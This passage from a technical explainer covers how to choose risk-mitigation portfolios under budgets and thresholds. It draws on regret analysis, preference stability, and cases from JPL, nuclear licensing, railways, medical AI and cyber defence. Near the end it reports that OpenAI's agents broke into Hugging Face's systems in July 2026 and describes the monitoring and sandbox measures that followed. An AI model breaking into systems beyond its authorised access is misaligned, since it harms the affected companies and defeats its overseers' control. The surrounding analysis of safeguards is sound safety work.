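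Even without weights, someone has to make value judgements in choosing the list of impacts and the 0.5% limit. The study scored each impact as 0, 1, 3 or 9, and Żebrowski and colleagues warn that a different scale could lead to different conclusions. Doubling every score would change nothing, but changing the 9 to a 20 would make rare large failures count for more and could change which portfolios are Pareto-optimal. Żebrowski and colleagues recommend natural units, such as money for repair costs. The approach takes the probabilities as given, so a team has to test those separately.

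### Minimax regret

Someone eventually has to pick one portfolio from the list. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for this in 1951. For each set of weights, the regret of a portfolio is its expected loss minus that of the best portfolio for those weights. The rule picks the portfolio whose largest regret is smallest. For the three groups, the regrets are:

| Portfolio | Developers | Users | Public | Largest regret |
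|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M4 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| M2 and M4 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| M1 and M2 | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.053 |
| M3 and M4 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

M1 and M4 win by a wide margin. Only the developers rank them first, but no group would lose much by accepting them, whereas the users' first choice would be very bad for the public. The average weights happened to select the same pair. Liesiö suggests another rule, picking the portfolio with the best worst case, and it also selects M1 and M4 here.

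The rule needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on the most extreme weights the team includes. It also treats 0.014 on the users' scale as equal to 0.014 on the public's, even though each group divided its own total of 1 among the objectives and one group may care more about the whole matter than the other.

An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose portfolio X loses 0 in one case and 10 in another, while Y loses 8 and 4. Their largest regrets are 6 and 8, so the rule picks X. Now add Z, which loses 20 and 0. X's largest regret rises to 10, because Z loses nothing in the second case, and Y's stays at 8. The rule now picks Y, although neither X nor Y has changed. The team should therefore remove options it would never choose before it calculates regrets.

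### Why weights change over time

Even a team that agrees on its weights today may give different ones next year. It may have learned something, such as how long victims of a data leak take to recover. The ranges may have changed, or new people may have joined because, for example, a hospital has started using the agent. Or the team may never have had settled preferences and only formed them while answering the questions.

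Kuller, Beutler and Lienert (2023), in *Preference change in stakeholder group-decision processes in the public sector*, followed 100 stakeholders in three real public decisions, each with three to five workshops several months apart. People often changed how they ranked the objectives, and the changes didn't steadily shrink, although those who kept attending came to agree somewhat more. The top-ranked objectives were fairly stable. Neither the changes nor the disagreements affected which alternatives came out best and worst.

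*Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods* (Lienert, Duygan and Zheng, 2016), an earlier study of a Swiss wastewater decision, is similarly reassuring. Weights changed over time and differed between two methods, with swing weighting the more stable, but one unconventional option still came first or second out of six in 92% of the surveys and interviews. These results probably overstate how stable a choice of mitigations would be. Coming second isn't enough if the developer can buy only one portfolio, and portfolios that share most of their mitigations tend to score more alike than six separate designs, so their ranking can change more easily.

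Some of the change is noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when it was difficult. Some participants relied on fewer and fewer of the patients' characteristics. They may have been working out what they cared about, or just getting tired. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell which from the choices alone, and that future studies should also collect participants' reasons.

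The developer can use the same design and ask some swing-weighting questions twice in one meeting. If B's weight differs by 0.05 between the two answers, a change of 0.05 a year later means little. A larger change with a stated reason deserves more attention.

### Separating changed values from changed facts

A change in what people value belongs in the weights, while a change in the facts usually belongs in the estimates of likelihood, impact or effectiveness. If the public becomes more worried about privacy because leaks now expose more people, raising both the impact estimate and the privacy weight would count the change twice.

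A changed range is easy to record wrongly because it alters both the weights and the impacts. When C's worst level moved to 300,000 people, the weights became 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43. If the team enters these weights but forgets to reduce the impacts on C, the best pair narrowly changes to M3 and M4, and the developer would replace its classifier because of a clerical error. Parnell (2009) describes a swing weight matrix, which sets out an objective's importance and its range explicitly. Keeping one would let next year's team see whether the importance or the range had changed.

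An engineer can correct a likelihood when new data arrive, but new weights express changed values and need the agreement of whoever was entitled to set the old ones. Otherwise, staff who dislike the result can keep asking about the weights until the answer changes.

### When to repeat the analysis

The thresholds from the sensitivity tests can serve as triggers. The developer can write them down when it makes the purchase and check them against new evidence:

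| Trigger | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The measured chance of usable help falls below 0.12 or rises above 0.36 | The selection |
| Tests show that 27% or more of misuse gets past both the classifier and safety training | The selection at a budget of 12 |
| A mitigation, a price or the budget changes | The selection |
| The developer retrains the agent or gives it new tools | Likelihoods, impacts and effectiveness |
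| An incident occurs that matches no listed risk | The list of risks, then everything that depends on it |
| A new group of people starts using the agent or could be harmed by it | Objectives, ranges and weights |

Some facts change too quickly for a yearly review. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2025) gives the example of a power company that discovers a compromised communication device while it is already responding to an attack. The paper's system updates its estimates and searches for new countermeasures during the incident. For instance, if a software flaw appears in a public catalogue of exploited flaws, the system sets the flaw's probability of exploitation to 1. It then favours measures that keep appearing in the best portfolios over many runs. This guards against an unlucky search, but a measure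 that appears in every run may still depend on a doubtful assumption used in all of them.

The developer should also set a date for a full review, because a threat can grow without triggering anything. Żebrowski and colleagues cite evidence that the expected time to break into a system falls as the number of intrusions grows, which eventually makes any fixed set of defences obsolete.

Crossing a threshold doesn't always justify a new purchase. Once the developer has paid for the classifier, switching to the restricted environment costs another 6 units, and the developer may recover none of the money spent on the classifier. The new pair has to be enough better to justify the extra 6 units.

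### When information is worth more than another mitigation

Information reduces expected loss only if it could change what the developer buys. Suppose the developer has a budget of 9 units, and a study costing 1 unit would reveal the true chance that the agent gives usable help. If the developer plans to buy M1 and M4 for 8 units, it can pay for the study with the remaining unit, which wouldn't buy anything else on the list. But the other two pairs that might prove best each cost 9 units, so after paying for the study, the developer couldn't switch to either of them.

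With a budget of 10, the developer has a real choice. It can spend all 10 units on safety training and the restricted environment (M2 and M3), or pay for the study and then buy the best pair for 9. The answer depends on how uncertain the estimate is. In both rows below, the average chance of usable help is 0.2:

| Possible true values | Expected loss with the study | Expected loss with M2 and M3 |
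|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (probability 2/3) or 0.4 (1/3) | 0.146 | 0.141 |
| 0.05 (probability 0.7) or 0.55 (0.3) | 0.124 | 0.141 |

In the first row, the study would always change the purchase, but the new pair would be only slightly better than M1 and M4, so the developer should buy the extra mitigation instead. In the second row, the developer could make a much larger mistake without the study, so the study is worth more than the extra mitigation. These figures are upper limits on the developer's expected gain because they assume a perfect study, and a real one would sometimes give the wrong answer.

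Further study also takes time, and if the agent is already in use, people may be harmed while the developer waits for the results. The developer can avoid most of that delay by first buying the mitigations that belong to every plausible portfolio, then studying only the rest.

Asking a team about its values may be the easiest way to get useful information. In the example where the team agreed only on the order of the objectives, the choice depended on whether A's weight was above 0.67. One more question in the same meeting could have settled that, whereas a precise estimate of how often the restricted environment stops a leak would probably have made no difference.

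## How the method has fared in engineering and in AI

A study of the method can show that a search finds mitigation portfolios that score better in the model, that people who use the method make better decisions, or that fewer accidents follow. Better scores are the easiest to show, because the researcher only has to run the model. But a portfolio chosen on wrong estimates can score well without preventing any accidents.

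Showing that the method reduces accidents is much harder. Suppose it lowers the chance that a product causes a serious incident from 20% a year to 17%. Researchers would need to follow about 2,600 products with the method and 2,600 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reactor accidents are far rarer, so a comparison of reactors would need many more.

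### DDP at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

JPL used DDP in its "Team X" meetings, where up to 30 experts in fields such as propulsion, communications and navigation spend a few hours or days drafting a mission concept. Gay and colleagues explain that this draft may commit the project to solar instead of nuclear power, and that all later work builds on it. A DDP exercise typically took a dozen or more experts three or four half-days. The models could still become complicated, as when four people discussing one project produced a densely connected model in under a week.

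One exercise was meant to find the most cost-effective way to get software for monitoring a spacecraft's health ready for use. A sample model on that subject lists risks such as a customer with no money and an untried route to certification. Its mitigations include joining the mission's operations team and using a bug tracker. Another exercise was used to plan how to select and deploy prototype software. JPL also kept the models as a record of why teams had made their decisions.

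Gay and colleagues report that savings exceeded $1 million in at least two sessions and $100,000 in others. Teams also reduced mass and power consumption, and replaced uncertain risks in the design with more predictable ones. At some meetings they found and dealt with significant risks that had not been obvious.

These are the developers' own reports. Feather helped create DDP and is a co-author of the paper, and Tim Menzies, another co-author, had worked for JPL on contract. They don't say how many sessions saved nothing or how anyone estimated what each project would otherwise have spent, and they describe no control group. Some of the benefit may have come simply from getting a dozen specialists to discuss a design while it was still easy to change. A fair test would give two similar groups the same project, one with DDP and one with an ordinary list of risks, and ask outside experts to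 compare the plans.

The savings are even weaker evidence for automated selection. Cornford and colleagues wrote in 2002 that users had so far picked mitigations by hand. They mostly clicked on a risk in a bar chart and chose from the measures that reduce it. This resembles funding the largest risk first, which did worst in the running example, although DDP could re-sort the bars after each choice.

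The team had just added its first automated search, a genetic algorithm, which makes small changes to good portfolios and builds on the best ones. On problems small enough to check, its results agreed very well with the known answers. The later KEYS2 experiments also measured speed and model scores. Neither test shows whether teams plan better missions with an automated search than by choosing mitigations by clicking on bars.

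### Safety upgrades at US nuclear plants

US nuclear licensing uses a related calculation. To renew a plant's operating licence, its owner must consider further ways to prevent severe accidents or limit the damage, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already considered them for that plant. The NRC calls these measures severe accident mitigation alternatives.

The NRC initially proposed not to require the analysis, partly because it judged the environmental risk from severe accidents to be low. Its staff changed their position after public comments and a 1989 court decision, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, concluding that their reasons for leaving the analysis out were not legally sufficient (NRC, 2000).

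NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, publishes a template for the analysis, based on the NRC's own handbook. In outline, the calculation works as follows:

1. Analysts take the possible accidents and their yearly frequencies from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment.
2. They estimate the cost of each accident, including damaged property and a dollar value for the radiation doses people would receive.
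3. They multiply frequency by cost and add up the results over the licence period. The total is the value of eliminating the risk completely.
4. For each alternative, they estimate how much of that total it would remove, and compare this benefit with its price.

The dollar value assigned to a radiation dose acts as a weight. Doubling it would raise the estimated benefit of every measure that prevents exposure, and some that had narrowly failed the comparison would pass.

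The *Beaver Valley Power Station Units 1 & 2 License Renewal Application* estimates that eliminating all risk of core damage at the Pennsylvania plant would be worth $5,120,856 over 20 years. Most of this benefit comes from avoided radiation doses and property damage outside the plant. A measure that costs more than $5.1 million therefore fails the cost-benefit test, even if it makes core damage impossible. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth about $512,000.

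The analysts found that existing equipment and procedures already covered many of the alternatives. They still listed several potentially cost-beneficial ones for Unit 1, including a change to the emergency procedures for isolating a faulty steam generator. Listing these candidates didn't commit the owner to adopting them, because the rule requires an applicant only "to consider alternatives", in the words of an NRC review plan.

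The calculation has no fixed budget. Each measure only has to prevent losses worth at least its price, so the analyst doesn't need to search for the best combination. This can go wrong when measures overlap. Suppose two measures each cost $300,000 and each would prevent the same type of accident, which accounts for a tenth of Beaver Valley's risk. Either one alone is worth buying because it prevents $512,000 in losses, but buying both costs $600,000 and prevents no more. The portfolio search that Mancuso and colleagues ran on a reactor airlock would avoid this mistake.

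Like any expected loss, the total of $5.1 million also doesn't distinguish a fairly likely, moderate accident from a very unlikely catastrophe.

This is good evidence that a regulator and an industry can use expected loss routinely on real plants, with published figures that outsiders can challenge. To show that using expected loss improves decisions, someone would have to check which measures owners adopted and whether they would have adopted them anyway.

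### A fixed budget on the railway

Railway managers more often have a fixed sum to spend. *Maximum Risk Reduction with a Fixed Budget in the Railway Industry* (Weli, 2013) uses dynamic programming to choose safety measures for a 70-kilometre line with 34 stations. It selects from lists of 20 measures against platform accidents, 42 against derailments and 81 against collisions. A fourth case, with data from a train manufacturer, has 18 measures to stop train doors from trapping passengers and dragging them along the platform.

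Weli used the door case to compare the method with the railway's usual rule, which accepts a measure if it costs no more than the losses it prevents. Seven measures pass. They cost £188,000 and prevent losses of about £2.21 million. With a budget of £188,000, dynamic programming achieves exactly the same reduction. The results differ only with larger budgets:

| Budget | Losses prevented under the usual rule | Losses prevented with dynamic programming |
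|---|---|---|
| £188,000 | £2,210,000 | £2,210,000 |
| £250,000 | £2,210,000 | £2,234,000 |
| £350,000 | £2,210,000 | £2,264,000 |

The usual rule stops spending at £188,000 because none of the remaining measures is worth its price. Dynamic programming, which Weli concludes is superior, spends another £162,000, for a total of £350,000, to prevent another £54,000 in losses. The railway would do better to keep the extra money or spend it on a different risk. Todinov, one of Weli's supervisors, made the same objection to knapsack methods a year later.

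An optimiser should be most useful when the budget is too small for all the measures that pass, because the usual rule doesn't determine which of them to drop. Weli's comparison doesn't include such a budget. Even if it did, the gain might be small on these figures. With £100,000, for example, buying measures in order of benefit per pound and skipping any that cost more than the money left gives the best portfolio.

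The inputs also contain errors that no solver would detect. One of the seven measures, a display on the outside of the train that warns when the doors are about to close, appears twice with identical figures, and both methods select it twice. This adds about £53,000 of double-counted benefit, almost as much as the gain from dynamic programming at a budget of £350,000. In the derailment case, the listed costs of the chosen measures add up to ten times the stated total.

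Weli acknowledges that the method works only for independent measures. Their independence is doubtful here because all 18 measures address the same kind of accident. Cameras covering blind spots on the platform and CCTV in the control centre would often reveal the same trapped passenger, so installing both would bring less than the sum of their listed benefits.

Weli validated the program on knapsack exercises with known answers. It solved them correctly, which confirms that it finds the highest score. The thesis doesn't compare door accidents before and after a railway followed its recommendations.

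### Ethical requirements for medical AI

Most medical AI systems will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, so their developers will need a formal process for managing risk. Panels of experts currently decide by trial and error which risks to reduce. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) presents a program to help them. The program uses ethical requirements such as transparency, confidentiality and human oversight in place of weighted objectives.

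The program gives each risk a single value based on its likelihood and severity, both on six-point scales. The panel can choose among three formulas for this value: the average of the two, their product, or likelihood times severity squared, which emphasises severe harms. The panel also supplies two other inputs:

- A matrix states how closely each risk relates to each requirement, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a very close one.
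- Each requirement has a ceiling on the risk it may face. A tool that diagnoses skin cancer might have a strict ceiling for explainability and a looser one for environmental impact.

For each requirement, the program averages the risk values, weighted by the matrix. Suppose privacy relates to unauthorised actions with a strength of 0.5 and to data leaks with a strength of 1. If these risks have values of 0.6 and 0.3, the average for privacy is (0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.4. If the ceiling is 0.3, the system fails.

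The solver then looks for target values that satisfy every ceiling while keeping the lowest risk value as high as possible. This is meant to avoid requiring more reduction than necessary, since some mitigations are expensive or impractical. But the model contains no prices, budget or list of mitigations, so the panel still has to find measures that reach the targets.

The basic form of the problem doesn't need a solver. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the lowest risk value can't exceed the strictest ceiling. Setting every risk equal to that ceiling satisfies all the requirements and reaches that limit, so no other solution can do better. If only whole numbers are allowed, the answer is the highest available value that doesn't exceed the ceiling. The specific values in the matrix don't affect the answer, as long as every requirement relates to at least one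 risk.

The matrix becomes useful once the panel adds restrictions, which Brayé and colleagues suggest it could do during a meeting. For example, if no measure can bring data leaks below 0.5 and the ceiling for privacy is 0.4, the value for unauthorised actions has to fall to 0.2.

Averaging creates a more serious problem, because a panel can make a system look safer by listing more risks. Suppose privacy relates only to data leaks, which have a value of 0.5, and the ceiling is 0.4, so the system fails. If the panel adds a minor privacy risk with a value of 0.1 and the same strength, the average drops to 0.3 and the system passes, although it is no safer. Expected loss doesn't have this flaw, because adding a risk can never reduce the total.

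Brayé and colleagues tested three solvers on 810 randomly generated problems, with 5 to 500 risks and 4 to 400 requirements. Each solver had up to 300 seconds per problem. The best one, Chuffed, handled all 81 combinations of settings under the two simpler formulas and 77 of them under the third. On seven cases where no solver could prove in time that its answer was the best, Chuffed's answers reached 89.6% to 98% of the best value.

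These tests measure speed and model scores on random matrices and ceilings, so they can't show whether a panel would protect patients better with the program than without it. Brayé and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't proved their whole-number version is equivalent to the original problem.

### A knapsack for cyber defences

Huff, Dale and colleagues (2026) come closer to the developer's problem in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning*, because they choose actual mitigations within a budget. However, they use AI to plan how organisations such as schools defend their networks against hackers, and don't address the safety of AI systems as such.

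Their system works in five steps:

1. It uses an organisation's ratings on 42 security practices to estimate what each mitigation would cost. A less experienced organisation uses up more of its budget on the same measure.
2. Language models and human analysts build profiles of about 180 groups of attackers from roughly 1,900 public reports.
3. A program learns which mitigations to buy by playing simulated attacks, with ten attackers at a time.
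4. A search reconstructs the likeliest attack paths and records which mitigations would block them.
5. A knapsack calculation selects the affordable set of these mitigations with the highest total value.

The value in the last step combines how likely the mitigation is to stop an attacker's technique, how high the scores are for the attack paths it appears on, and how often it appears. The number of appearances enters as a logarithm, so each additional appearance adds less than the one before. A high value therefore means the mitigation helps against many likely attacks.

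This value is not a reduction in expected loss. It has no unit and includes no weights for how much a stolen medical record matters compared with a disabled server. The knapsack also adds the values, so two mitigations that block the same step both count in full.

In the simulation, the defender wins if all ten attackers run out of resources before doing any damage. Over 1,000 simulated contests, the trained program won 37.5% of the time. For comparison, Huff and colleagues tested an optimiser that estimates each mitigation's benefit and picks the best affordable set. It won 33.9% of the time. In a second evaluation, with 7,000 contests for each version of the program, the trained program won only 2.6% of the time and the optimiser 1.8%.

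The trained program's advantage also depended on its settings. Six of the ten versions in the second evaluation scored below the optimiser, although one of those six faced stronger attackers and another had a smaller budget. Huff and colleagues nevertheless write that the trained program consistently outperformed the optimiser.

These contests don't test the knapsack step, because the trained program chose its mitigations before that step. The optimiser is closer to the method in the running example, since it multiplies the likelihood of each technique by a mitigation's effectiveness and works within a budget. The trained program also had an advantage because it practised in the simulator later used to evaluate it. The simulated attackers mostly follow sequences from past attacks instead of looking for the weakest point in the defences, so the results may overstate how well both the program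 and the optimiser perform.

Huff and colleagues then produced plans for two US school districts of similar size. Both plans included network segmentation, software that blocks suspicious behaviour on computers, user training and limits on who can change system settings. The second district's plan added rules for using accounts. The similarity between the plans is reassuring evidence that the method is consistent, but it doesn't show that the advice is good. The study has no data on whether either district carried out its plan or suffered fewer attacks afterwards.

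### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

For its most capable models, OpenAI instead uses the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

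OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company uses several layers of protection as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. As the model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls in the surrounding system become more important. Each move to a new stage requires a safety review of whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

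OpenAI starts from a required level of safety rather than a fixed budget, so the cost and release date have to change when the safeguards fall short.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident and early evidence about a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as reasons for strengthening monitoring, security and alignment research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also paused some internal training and held back Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

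These decisions are evidence that the company's standards can delay a release, which a budget calculation alone would never do, but they don't show how much harm the delays prevented. The incident is a reason for caution when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI now says it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

### The case for each approach

A threshold, like any fixed limit, is most useful when no affordable set of safeguards is good enough, because a hurried manager may otherwise treat the best set within the budget as permission to release. It also requires fewer uncertain estimates. OpenAI needs evidence that Astra can exploit well-protected systems and that the safeguards hold, but it doesn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophic attack or assign weights to its victims.

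Shared thresholds could also make caution less of a disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed requiring every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents.

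The weak point is deciding where the threshold lies and which safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's values, because they come from internal code. An internal advisory group may review whether safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the decision still rests largely with OpenAI, which wants to release its product.

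Engineers with limited time and computing power also can't tell from a threshold which safeguards to build first. A reviewer who only checks whether the protections are sufficient may approve two monitors that catch the same incidents, whereas calculating marginal benefits would show that the second adds little. An organisation with many products also has to divide its safety staff among them, including products that are below every threshold but can still cause harm.

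A developer can combine the two approaches by using the threshold as a hard limit in the portfolio search. Suppose the developer in the running example limits the yearly likelihood of R1 (help to a malicious user) to at most 0.1 because its agent is good at hacking. The classifier alone reduces the likelihood from 0.4 to 0.12, and safety training alone reduces it to 0.2. Within the budget of 9, only the two together meet the limit, with a likelihood of 0.06 if they fail independently.

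The limit therefore rules out the classifier and monitoring, the pair with the lowest expected loss. Choosing the classifier and safety training instead raises expected loss by 0.018, equivalent to about 35 victims of misuse. The developer should accept that increase only if it believes the expected loss understates how bad misuse could be, for example because one successful attack might harm far more than the 1,000 victims at the top of its scale.

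The developer also needs to test the two safeguards together. If they overlap as in the example of plain and disguised requests, the likelihood is 0.084, which still meets the limit. If training misses everything the classifier misses, the likelihood stays at 0.12. No pair within the budget would then be enough, and the developer would have to find more money or postpone the release.
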